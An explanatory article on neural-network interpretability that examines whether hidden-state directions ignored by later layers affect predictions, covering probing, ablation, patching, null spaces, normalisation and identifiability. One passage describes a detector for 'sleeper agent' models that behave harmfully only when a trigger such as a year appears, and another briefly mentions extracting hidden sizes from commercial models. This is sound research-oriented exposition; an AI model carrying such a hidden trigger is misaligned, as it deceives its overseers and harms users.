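# Whether directions that later layers ignore affect a neural network's predictions, and what this means for probing

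## What does it mean for a network to use or ignore a direction?

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers that earlier layers produced, and the list of numbers the network holds after a layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, has one hidden state at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In larger models, each hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

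Hidden states carry a lot of information about the input, and interpretability researchers have often found properties such as parts of speech, sentiment and sentence length in them. But the network's prediction may not depend on this information. Later layers may respond strongly to one change in a hidden state and not at all to another, and the hidden state can encode a fact about the input in directions they ignore.

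### Hidden states, directions and layers

A hidden state h with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a vector v of length 1, and the *component* of h along v is their dot product v·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Moving h by α along v gives h + αv, which raises the component along v by α and doesn't change the component along any perpendicular direction.

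A single coordinate is a direction too, since (1, 0) picks out the first number. But a network can represent a concept as a pattern across many coordinates, so researchers usually talk about directions rather than individual numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several concepts that seem to correspond to a direction, including a model's tendency to refuse a request.

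A simple layer takes the dot product of the hidden state h with each row of a matrix W, adds constants b, and passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output depends on h only through these dot products. A layer "reads" a direction if its output depends on the component of h along that direction. The last layer produces one score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which add up to 1 and are higher for answers with higher logits.

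Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, add a complication. Their blocks do not replace the hidden state but add to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Here Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and MLP is a block that processes each position separately. The vector h′_ℓ is the hidden state after adding the attention block's output. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Researchers call this sum the *residual stream*.

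Whatever an early block writes stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, so it can reach the output layer even if no block in between reads it. Attention also carries information forward, so a hidden state at one token can affect the predictions at later tokens. The "later layers" that ignore a direction therefore have to include everything the network computes after that hidden state, including the output layer and the computation at later tokens.

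### Four ways to study a hidden state

*Probing* means training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property of the input from the hidden state h. *Ablation* means removing a component of the hidden state and measuring how the output changes. To ablate a unit direction v, the researcher either sets the component along v to zero, by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, or sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a hidden state.

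*Activation patching* copies part of a hidden state from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save some of its hidden states, and write them over the corresponding ones in the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied part carries information about the landmark that the model uses to answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that what the experiment tests depends on the other prompt; with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure locates information about the prompt's language instead of the landmark.

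*Steering* adds a multiple of a vector to the hidden state to change the output. A common choice is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state when a concept is present minus the average when it is absent.

Probing is the only one of these techniques that doesn't use the later layers. A probe is trained only on hidden states and labels, so a researcher could delete every later layer, retrain the probe and get the same accuracy. The other techniques all change the hidden state and then run the rest of the network.

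### An example with two coordinates

A network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative might have a last hidden state of two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The first measures how favourable the review is, and the second is +1 if the review is in English and −1 if it is in French. The output layer computes a logit of h₁ for "positive" and −h₁ for "negative", with a weight of zero on h₂ in both cases.

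A favourable English review might give the hidden state (1, 1), and a favourable French one (1, −1). Both get the logits 1 and −1, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 88% for "positive". A probe can always identify the language from the sign of h₂, but changing h₂ has no effect on the prediction. Ablation changes (1, 1) to (1, 0), patching from the French review changes it to (1, −1), and steering with a large vector might change it to (1, 101). The probability stays at 88% in each case. Changing h₁ from 1 to −1, however, lowers it to about 12%.

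The language of the review is *decodable* from this hidden state, meaning that a separate classifier can recover it, but it is not *used*, meaning that no change in it within the range that real inputs produce changes the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output layer copies the middle one. For the input (3, 4, 5), the units hold 7, 12 and 5. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the last, but overwriting either unit leaves the output at 12.

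Both networks are artificial, but ordinary networks can also keep information after they have stopped using it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which accumulates easily in the residual stream. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports real cases in vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count from final-layer hidden states, even though replacing those states no longer affected the answer. Replacing some middle-layer states flipped the answer, even though probes found little information about the count in them. So decodability is not even a necessary sign of use, at least for the probes that researchers normally train.

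The distinction between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network uses became prominent in language research around 2020, when Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to remove a property from the hidden state and observe the model's behaviour instead of relying on a probe's accuracy. Yetman (2025), in the philosophical paper *Representation in large language models*, distinguishes between a state carrying information about something, the network being able to exploit that information, and the state actually playing a causal role in the network's behaviour. Yetman takes the success of a suitably simple probe, such as one that tells English input from French in a translation model, as evidence that the network can exploit the information. Testing whether it does so requires interventions.

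Interventions can also mislead when a network has a backup for the component being removed. Yetman compares the problem to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same moment, and would still have burned if only one of them had been prevented. If the film-review network kept two copies of h₁ and its output layer took the larger, setting one copy to zero on a favourable review would not change the output, but setting both to zero would. Heimersheim and Nanda describe something similar in real transformers, where backup components become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. The backups tend to compensate only partly (about 70% in one study they cite), so disabling the original component usually still has some effect. Even so, a single ablation that changes nothing doesn't by itself show that the network ignores what was removed.

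### Disconnected, dormant, or outside the measurement

An experiment on a direction can show no effect for different reasons, even without backups. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that illustrates two of them. The network takes a number x, forms the hidden state (x, 0, x), and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

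The first coordinate is a *disconnected direction*. It varies from input to input, but its output weight is zero, so changing its value has no effect on the output. The language coordinate h₂ in the film-review network is another example.

The second coordinate is a *dormant direction*. The output layer gives it the largest weight, but it is zero on every real input. When x = 3, the output is 3, and setting the second coordinate to 1 changes the output to 5. Patching would never reveal this, because the value copied from any other input is also zero. In larger networks, Makelov and colleagues use the term more loosely, for directions where values from real inputs make almost no difference but some other value would make a substantial one.

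Later layers may also read a direction whose effect falls outside the output that the researcher measures. For example, a good model completes "Mary and John sat down to eat, and John passed the salt to" with "Mary". Researchers often score such a model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the logits are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 4 for "the", and that these are the only candidates. A direction that signals "a name comes next" might add 3 to both names. The difference between them would stay at 3, so the direction would seem to have no effect, even though the probability of "the" would drop from 26% to under 2%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it filters out such effects, which is sensible for studying how the model chooses between names but misleading for studying what the model ignores.

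A direction can also affect later tokens without directly affecting the next one. Shafran and Geva (2026) allow for this in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* by adding up effects over several positions. How common such delayed effects are seems to depend on the model. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little sign that small models such as GPT-2 prepare information specifically for future tokens. They mostly compute features that help predict the next token and are also useful later. Preparation for later tokens was more important in larger models, so experiments on those models that check only the next token are more likely to wrongly classify a direction as ignored.

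The cases leave different traces in experiments:

| Direction | Can a probe decode a property from it? | Does patching in values from other inputs change the measured output? | Does an extreme value change the measured output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Often | Yes | Usually |
| Disconnected | Often | No | No |
| Dormant | Hardly, as there is little variation | Hardly | Yes |
| Read, but outside the measurement | Often | No | No, though another measurement would show a change |

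The disconnected direction and the direction whose effects fall outside the measurement look the same in every column. Only a broader measurement can distinguish them, such as one that compares the whole probability distribution and includes later tokens.

### How much is ignored, and when it matters

How much of a hidden state do later layers ignore in a real network? In the film-review network they ignore half, because it was built that way. Trained weights are seldom exactly zero, so for a language model the answer depends on how small an effect has to be before it counts as none. It also depends on how far the researcher moves the hidden state. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), for example, calls a direction "causally inert" when the logits have zero rate of change along it at a given input. This condition covers only very small movements, so a larger movement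 in the same direction could still change the logits. Shafran and Geva estimate that in four models of seven to nine billion parameters, most of the output's sensitivity lies in a number of directions equal to roughly 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. But these directions change with the context, so a direction that has little effect in one context may matter in another.

For some research purposes, it does not matter whether later layers ignore a direction. Barez and colleagues discuss a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave harmfully only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular year. The detector uses the mean difference between hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. The component along that direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, with a score above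 99%, where guessing gets 50%. The detector works equally well as an alarm whether or not later layers use the direction.

The same direction might be worthless for other purposes. If later layers ignore it, it cannot explain why the model produces the harmful output, and steering along it will not prevent that output. Someone compressing hidden states also has to decide whether to keep ignored directions, which preserve information about the input but do not contribute to the prediction.

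## When does moving along a direction leave the prediction exactly unchanged?

The film-review network ignores the language of a review because its output weights on the language coordinate are exactly zero. In other networks, an ignored direction can combine many coordinates that all have nonzero weights. Linear algebra can find such a direction even though it isn't obvious from looking at the weights.

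### Directions that a weight matrix maps to zero

Suppose the next step of a network computes f(Wh), where h is the hidden state, W is a weight matrix and f is any function. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then for every distance α

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv = Wh.

The function f receives the same input as before, so everything after it stays the same. The set of all v with Wv = 0 is the *null space* of W. For example, if the rows of W are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the null space is the line along (1, 1, 0). Changing either of the first two coordinates alone changes the input to f, but raising both by the same amount does not.

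If W has d columns, its null space has d − rank(W) dimensions, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The null space therefore always contains nonzero vectors when W has fewer rows than columns, but may contain only the zero vector otherwise.

In *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, Li and Short (2024) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. Its first layer had only 32 units, so that layer's null space had 752 dimensions, about 96% of the dimensions of the image space. Li and Short split each image into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it, then combined the null-space part of one digit with a faint copy of the perpendicular part of another. The result looks to a person like the first digit, but the network confidently classified it as the second.

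The size of the movement makes no difference. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) added null-space changes of increasing size to small colour photographs. At every size, the network's outputs changed by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Random noise over the same range of sizes changed them by 0.12 at the smallest and 5.0 at the largest.

### Why a classifier with C classes reads at most C − 1 dimensions

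Adding the same number c to every logit zᵢ also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. It multiplies each exp(zᵢ) by exp(c), and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits.

In a linear output layer, the logit of class i is zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. To know every difference between C logits, it is enough to compare each of the others with the last one:

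zᵢ − z_C = (wᵢ − w_C)·h + (bᵢ − b_C), for i = 1, …, C − 1.

The probabilities depend on h only through these C − 1 dot products. If h has d dimensions, the output layer ignores a subspace of at least d − (C − 1) dimensions.

Image classifiers often have many dimensions along which the final hidden state can move without changing the prediction. In *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Zou, Su and colleagues point out that leading networks for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet had final hidden states of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. They prove that the softmax output stays the same, at any distance, along at least *n* dimensions, where *n* is the size of the hidden state minus the number of classes. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, *n* is 1,048. Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the softmax output unchanged, which raises the minimum to 1,049. A two-class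 classifier with a hidden state of the same size would ignore at least 2,047 dimensions at its last layer.

This counting argument doesn't work for language models, because they have one class for every token in their vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 256,000 tokens, so the argument shows only that its output layer uses at most 255,999 dimensions. The model has 2,304 dimensions, so this limit doesn't rule out the output layer using all of them.

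The *unembedding*, the matrix that turns a language model's final hidden state into logits, could still have a null space if its columns were linearly dependent. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding the hidden sizes of commercial models that also tests for this. They collected logits for many random prompts and counted how many linearly independent directions the logits covered. This number cannot exceed the rank of the unembedding. For LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B it was 4,096 and 8,192, the full size of the hidden state in both cases, so these unembeddings map no direction exactly to zero. Because the softmax ignores an equal change to all the logits, it could add at most one ignored direction, if moving along that direction raised all the logits equally.

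GPT-2 Small seemed to be an exception, with 757 dimensions instead of 768. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation at higher numerical precision, all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses "dark space" for nearly null directions like these, defined as the directions that belong to the smallest 5% of the unembedding's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds to each of a set of perpendicular directions. Moving within the dark space has a negligible but nonzero direct effect on the logits.

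### Several layers, skip connections and later tokens

So far the hidden state has been one step away from the output. With more layers in between, whether moving along a direction leaves the prediction exactly unchanged depends on how those layers are connected.

In a plain chain, each layer replaces the hidden state and the next layer receives only the replacement, so later layers cannot recover what an earlier one maps to zero. In a network that computes A₂A₁h, moving h along a direction v has no effect if A₁v = 0, or if A₁v is nonzero but A₂ maps it to zero. Nonlinear functions add cases that depend on the input, as Chen and colleagues show for the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU receives −2, raising its input by 1.5 leaves its output at 0, but raising it by 3 changes its output to 1.

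A skip connection keeps what a plain chain would throw away. A block B with a skip connection turns h into h + B(h). If B ignores the direction v, then

(h + αv) + B(h + αv) = (h + B(h)) + αv.

When a block ignores a direction, a skip connection still carries movement along that direction through unchanged. Take a hidden state of (2, 5) and a block that computes B(h) = (2h₁, 0), which doesn't depend on the second coordinate. Without the skip connection, the next hidden state would be (4, 0) whether the second coordinate was 5 or 9. With it, the next hidden state is (6, 5) or (6, 9), so the output layer can still use the difference.

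So the output layer must also ignore the direction, unless some block reads it and cancels it by adding −(v·h)v to the residual stream. A block can do this only if its weights are exactly right.

In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule for small movements. A block with a skip connection multiplies a small movement v by a matrix A, which is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the function the block adds to its input. The movement v has no first-order effect on the prediction if and only if Av has none at the next layer. When A is invertible, the space of ignored directions has the same dimension before and after the block, so depth by itself adds no exactly ignored directions. Without skip connections, that space can grow at each narrow layer as one goes back through the network.

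The direction must also be in the null space of every matrix that reads the residual stream. Within each transformer block, attention has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, and the MLP has at least one of its own. Li and Short describe the same constraint in image networks. A single 3 × 3 filter turns an image of 28 × 28 pixels into one of 26 × 26, so it ignores 784 − 676 = 108 dimensions. A layer with six such filters ignores only the directions that all six ignore, and there are usually none.

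Real transformers read some coordinates less than others. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) studied "massive activations", a handful of coordinates whose values stay far above the rest through most of the network. In four models with between 135 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the query, value and MLP input matrices gave these coordinates less weight than almost any others. The paper calls this "read-blindness" and argues that it is why later blocks don't bring the activations back down.

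The value matrices still give massive coordinates some weight, however. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use a score that would be 1 for a coordinate with zero weight and 0.5 for an average one. The typical massive coordinate scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in the layer whose value matrix gave it the least weight. By their formula, its squared weight there was still about 28% to 43% of the average. Since these coordinates also hold unusually large values, it would be a mistake to treat them as ignored.

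A change to one token's activation can affect later tokens through its keys and values. The keys help determine how much a later token attends to this one, and the values determine what the later token receives from it. This can happen up to and including the last attention block, after which the network processes each position separately.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines which features a model learns because of this route. It compares an ordinary small language model, trained on simple children's stories, with a "myopic" one, whose hidden states are not trained to help later predictions. Probes recovered grammatical features such as parts of speech about equally well from both models. But the ordinary model began to learn how far into the story a token was because that information helped with predictions at later tokens.

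### Normalisation breaks the simple rule

Most transformers rescale the hidden state before each block and again before the output layer. Many recent ones use *RMSNorm*, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε).

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every coordinate contributes to the length, so each one affects the scale of all the others, even if every weight matrix multiplies it by zero.

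Moving along a coordinate with zero output weight can still change the prediction if the output layer applies RMSNorm. In a network with three coordinates, the output layer might apply RMSNorm, then use the first two coordinates as the logits of two classes and give the third a weight of zero. For the hidden state (3, 4, 0), the root mean square is √(25/3) ≈ 2.89, the logits are about 1.04 and 1.39, and the probability of the favoured class is about 0.59. Moving along the third coordinate to (3, 4, 12) raises the root mean square to √(169/3) ≈ 7.51. This shrinks the logits to about 0.40 and 0.53 and lowers the probability to about 0.53.

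The movement is in the null space of the output weights, yet it changes the prediction by making the network less confident. It cannot change which class has the higher logit, because dividing both logits by the same positive number preserves their order. *Entropy neurons* adjust a language model's confidence in this way. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes them as writing almost exclusively into the unembedding's approximate null space.

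Normalisation can also make two experiments on the same direction give different results. Suppose the film-review network applied RMSNorm before its output layer, whose weights on the language coordinate are zero. For a favourable English review, (1, 1), the probability of "positive" would still be about 88%. Patching in the language of a French review gives (1, −1), which has the same length, so the probability doesn't change. Ablating the language gives (1, 0), which is shorter, so the probability rises to about 94%. Steering to (1, 101), which is much longer, lowers the probability to about 51%.

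Multiplying the whole hidden state by a positive number doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, apart from the tiny effect of ε, so (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) produce the same prediction. But this moves the hidden state along its own direction, which differs from input to input. The prediction also stays the same only where the network goes straight from normalisation to the output. Earlier in a transformer, doubling the hidden state doesn't double what the next block adds to it, so the proportions of the two in the sum change.

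*LayerNorm*, an older method that GPT-2 uses, gives exactly the same output when its input moves along the direction whose entries are all equal. Before rescaling, it subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this removes the component along that direction. For example, adding 2 to each coordinate of (3, 4, 0) gives (5, 6, 2), and subtracting the average turns both vectors into (2/3, 5/3, −7/3).

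Moving along the all-ones direction leaves the prediction unchanged even in a deep transformer, provided that LayerNorm comes before every block and before the output layer. Skip connections carry the shift forward, but LayerNorm removes it from the input to the output layer and to every block, including the attention blocks that pass information to later tokens. In *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023) use this to convert a transformer with d dimensions into an equivalent one with d − 1, which runs between 1% and 10% faster.

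Carlini and colleagues detected the missing dimension from models' outputs. After they subtracted the average logits, the logits of models with LayerNorm spanned one fewer dimension than the hidden state, while those of LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, spanned as many dimensions as the hidden state. They also found the drop in ada and babbage, two commercial OpenAI models whose weights they could not see.

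### Small movements and large ones

In the RMSNorm example, a step of size a along the third coordinate from (3, 4, 0) changes the length of the hidden state from 5 to √(25 + a²). The length's rate of change is exactly zero at a = 0, so a small step barely affects the prediction. A step of 0.1 lowers the probability by less than 0.002 percentage points, but a step of 12 lowers it by about 5 points.

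The *Jacobian* describes the effect of very small steps. It is a matrix J whose entry in row i and column j says how fast logit i changes as coordinate j of the hidden state changes. For a small distance α,

z(h + αv) ≈ z(h) + αJv.

The directions with Jv = 0 form the null space of the Jacobian, and *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* calls them causally inert. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) describes the same idea geometrically. It measures the length of a movement v as ‖Jv‖, the size of its effect, so movements in the null space have length zero.

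If the probabilities matter rather than the logits, the common shift has to come out. Wang and colleagues measure the change in the prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In terms of logits, their result is

KL ≈ ½ α² Varₚ[(Jv)ᵢ].

The variance is over tokens i, weighted by their predicted probabilities p. It is zero if every logit changes at the same rate, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. It can also be very small if the only logits that change at a different rate belong to tokens with very low predicted probabilities.

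In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the approximation for the logits is exact as long as the same ReLUs stay on and the same ones stay off. Within that range, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so moving along a direction with Jv = 0 doesn't change the logits. The ReLU that receives −2 has a derivative of zero, and its output doesn't change until its input rises above 0. Transformers have attention, normalisation and usually smooth activation functions, so the Jacobian generally gives only an approximation for them.

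Sets of points with the same output also tend to be curved, as *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) shows for a small network. For example, the function h₁² + h₂² has zero derivative along (0, 1) at the point (1, 0), but moving one unit in that direction changes the output from 1 to 2. The output stays at 1 only if the point moves along a circle. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) traces such curves for transformers by taking a short step in the Jacobian's null space, recomputing the null space at the new point, and repeating. Steering normally adds a fixed vector, so it can leave the curve even if it starts in a null direction.

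*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the *behavioural null space* as the set of changes v that satisfy ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every hidden state h in a chosen set X. Here, ψ stands for all the later layers. Each v has a specific length as well as a direction, so adding half of v may change the prediction even though adding all of it does not. In the RMSNorm example, adding (0, 0, −24) to (3, 4, 12) gives (3, 4, −12), which has the same length and produces the same prediction. Adding (0, 0, −12) instead gives (3, 4, 0), and the probability goes back up to 0.59.

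Li and Short's definition of a null space for nonlinear functions is stricter. It requires that the output stay the same from every starting point and for every multiple of v. Applied to the three-coordinate network with RMSNorm, the definitions give different answers:

| Version | Which hidden states? | How large a change? | What the RMSNorm network ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null space of the whole computation | All | Any multiple of v | Nothing |
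| Behavioural null space | Every one in a chosen set X | Exactly v | (0, 0, −24), if the third coordinate is 12 throughout X |
| Null space of the Jacobian | One | Vanishingly small | The third coordinate at (3, 4, 0), among other directions |

A change can be in the behavioural null space without being in the Jacobian's null space, and vice versa. At (3, 4, 12), changing the third coordinate to −12 leaves the prediction unchanged, although a small step along that coordinate affects it. At (3, 4, 0), the derivative along the third coordinate is zero, but changing that coordinate to 12 affects the prediction. Researchers therefore can't infer from a zero gradient that patching will have no effect, or from a patch with no effect that the gradient is zero.

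### Classifiers that lose no information

A network can ignore most of its hidden state when making a prediction, even if that state retains all the information in the input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) demonstrated this with image classifiers made entirely of invertible steps, so one can recover the original image exactly by running the network backwards from its final hidden state.

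To be invertible, the network has to keep as many numbers as it receives, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the logits are the first 1,000 numbers of the final hidden state, and the prediction doesn't depend on the rest.

Jacobsen and colleagues used this to build images with a chosen prediction. They combined the logits of one image, such as a dog, with the remaining numbers of another, such as a bus, and ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the bus, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the dog for all 1,000 classes. In the final hidden state, the prediction stays constant along the straight line from one set of remaining numbers to the other. The nonlinear layers bend that line into a curve in the space of images.

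Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for putting enough information about the class into the logits but doesn't penalise it for leaving other information about the class in the unused coordinates. A network trained with this objective alone can retain every detail of an image while its prediction depends on less than 1% of the dimensions of the final hidden state. Jacobsen and colleagues proposed adding a term that trains a second classifier to read the class from the unused coordinates and trains the network to make that classifier fail.

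## What do linearity results show about the information a classifier uses?

Jacobsen and colleagues built classifiers that kept information about the class in coordinates that the output layer ignored. Those networks were unusual because every layer was invertible. For ordinary networks, much of the evidence about hidden states comes from linear methods, such as using a linear probe to recover a property or a linear map to align the hidden states of two models. Some of these results follow from the network's accuracy alone, and others depend on conditions that many classifiers don't meet.

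### What linear separability proves

Two groups of hidden states are *linearly separable* if some direction v and threshold t put v·h above t for every hidden state in one group and below t for every one in the other. A linear output layer can classify every input correctly only if the classes are linearly separable in the last hidden state. With two classes, it chooses the first when z₁ > z₂, which means

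(w₁ − w₂)·h > b₂ − b₁.

If this choice is always right, w₁ − w₂ points in a separating direction. With more classes, the same argument works for each pair.

So if a classifier is accurate, its accuracy already guarantees that a probe can recover the class from the last hidden state. The probe's success also doesn't show which direction the output layer uses. Suppose the last hidden state of a review classifier is (y, y), where y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and the output layer has weights (1, 0). Each coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but changing the second has no effect on the prediction. Accuracy neither requires nor rules out separability for other properties, such as the language of the review.

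Linear probes became popular after Alain and Bengio trained one on each layer of several image classifiers in 2016. They found that the classes were easier to separate at deeper layers. But separating the classes with a probe at an early layer shows only that a linear function can recover the label there. The later layers are not linear and may compute the label in another way.

For example, take an early hidden state (a, b, c) in which a equals the label y, while b and c are each +1 or −1 and their product is y. The later layers could compute

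ReLU(b + c) + ReLU(−b − c) − 1,

which is 1 when b and c are equal and −1 when they differ. This network classifies every input correctly without using a. A linear probe would also be perfect, but only because of a. No linear probe can recover y from b and c alone, although these are the coordinates the network uses.

### Two models with the same predictions

Another line of research starts from the predictions and works back to the hidden state. If two models give the same probabilities for every input, how different can their hidden states be? Statisticians call this a question of *identifiability*. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition the last hidden states of the two models differ only by an invertible linear map. Their theorem covers models whose logits are dot products between the last hidden state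 and a weight vector for each class, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers. (Biases fit in too, if the hidden state has an extra coordinate that is always 1.)

The proof is short. Let h(x) and h̃(x) be the last hidden states of the two models for input x, each with d numbers, and let wᵢ and w̃ᵢ be their output weights for class i. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between the two logits. Since the models agree on every probability,

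(wᵢ − w₀)·h(x) = (w̃ᵢ − w̃₀)·h̃(x)

for every class i and every input x, where class 0 is any fixed class. Choose d other classes, make the differences wᵢ − w₀ the rows of a matrix D, and build D̃ from the second model in the same way. Then D h(x) = D̃ h̃(x). If both matrices are invertible,

h(x) = D⁻¹D̃ h̃(x),

and the same matrix A = D⁻¹D̃ works for every input.

The *diversity condition* requires D and D̃ to be invertible. This takes at least d + 1 classes, so an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and a last hidden state of 2,048 numbers can't meet it. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions. The LLaMA unembeddings that Carlini and colleagues tested have full rank, so they either meet the condition or miss it by one dimension.

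Under the diversity condition, linear probes carry over from one model to the other. If a probe reads a property from v·h, then v·h = v·(A h̃) = (Aᵀv)·h̃, so a probe with weights Aᵀv gives the same readings on the second model. This works because the output layer has no ignored directions. Any movement of the last hidden state changes the difference between at least one pair of logits. But the change may be tiny or affect only tokens with almost no chance of appearing, so the theorem doesn't show that a property has much influence on the model's usual predictions.

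"Last hidden state" here means the vector that the output layer multiplies, after any final normalisation. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models' hidden states at the last layer and at three earlier layers. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the two are unrelated. The last hidden states correlated much more strongly across models than the earlier ones did. This fits the theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the four models have hidden states of different sizes and don't make identical predictions.

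### What the predictions leave undetermined

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped the diversity condition and worked out what two models with the same predictions must still have in common. Let F be the space that the last hidden states span, and G the space that the differences between output weights span. A component of the hidden state can affect the prediction only if real hidden states have it and the output weights respond to it. Marconato and colleagues therefore define two subspaces. *M* is what remains of G after projecting it onto F, and *N* is what remains of F after projecting it onto G. For every input and class,

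h·(wᵢ − w₀) = (P_M h)·(P_N(wᵢ − w₀)),

where P_M and P_N are the projections onto M and N. The two subspaces always have the same number of dimensions, which the paper calls the model's *effective complexity*.

The paper gives an example in three dimensions, with perpendicular directions e₁, e₂ and e₃. The hidden states span e₁ and e₂, and the weight differences span e₁ and e₃, so e₂ is a disconnected direction and e₃ is a dormant one. Both M and N are the line along e₁, and the effective complexity is 1. (The paper gives the projector onto G as e₂e₂ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ, apparently by mistake. The paper's conclusion follows from the correct projector, e₁e₁ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ.)

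M and N can also differ. For example, if every hidden state has the form (x, 0) and the only weight difference is (1, 1), then M is the line along (1, 0) and N is the line along (1, 1). The second coordinate is perpendicular to M, but raising it would still change the prediction. A component perpendicular to M is guaranteed to be harmless only if real hidden states already contain it. The rest of the space may contain dormant directions.

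According to the paper's Theorem 5, two models give the same probabilities for every input if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps connect their components in M and in N, with the two maps matched so that dot products stay the same. The models' hidden states can have different sizes. The theorem doesn't constrain the part of a hidden state outside M, so two models can differ there in any way and still make the same predictions.

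Marconato and colleagues give an example with a hidden state of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and three possible tokens, whose output weights are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The logits are h₁, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Changing h₁ shifts all the logits equally, so only h₂ affects the prediction. They then add a wave-shaped distortion to h₁. The resulting second model makes the same predictions, but no linear map can match its hidden states to the first model's.

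In such a model, h₁ could record the language of a text, +1 for English and −1 for French, while h₂ is unrelated to language. A linear probe would then identify the language every time. A second model could set h₁ to 0 for every text, and the probe would do no better than chance. A third could set h₁ to 0 for English and to +1 or −1 equally often for French. Its h₁ would still reveal the language, but a linear probe would get at most 75% right on an even mix of texts, because no single threshold separates the middle value from both outer ones. All three models would make the same predictions. For the input with h₂ = 2, they would give the tokens probabilities of about 12%, 87% and 2%.

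Some linear properties must be the same in every model with the same predictions. The paper's Theorem 14 describes them in terms of a text s and a question q that follows it, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly on a subspace Γ if, for every text, the hidden state after the question is a fixed linear function of the hidden state before it, as far as Γ is concerned:

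P_Γ h(s, q) = P_Γ(A h(s) + a).

If Γ contains the difference between the output weights for "yes" and "no", the model's log-odds for "yes" over "no" are

(w_yes − w_no)·h(s, q) = (Aᵀ(w_yes − w_no))·h(s) + constant.

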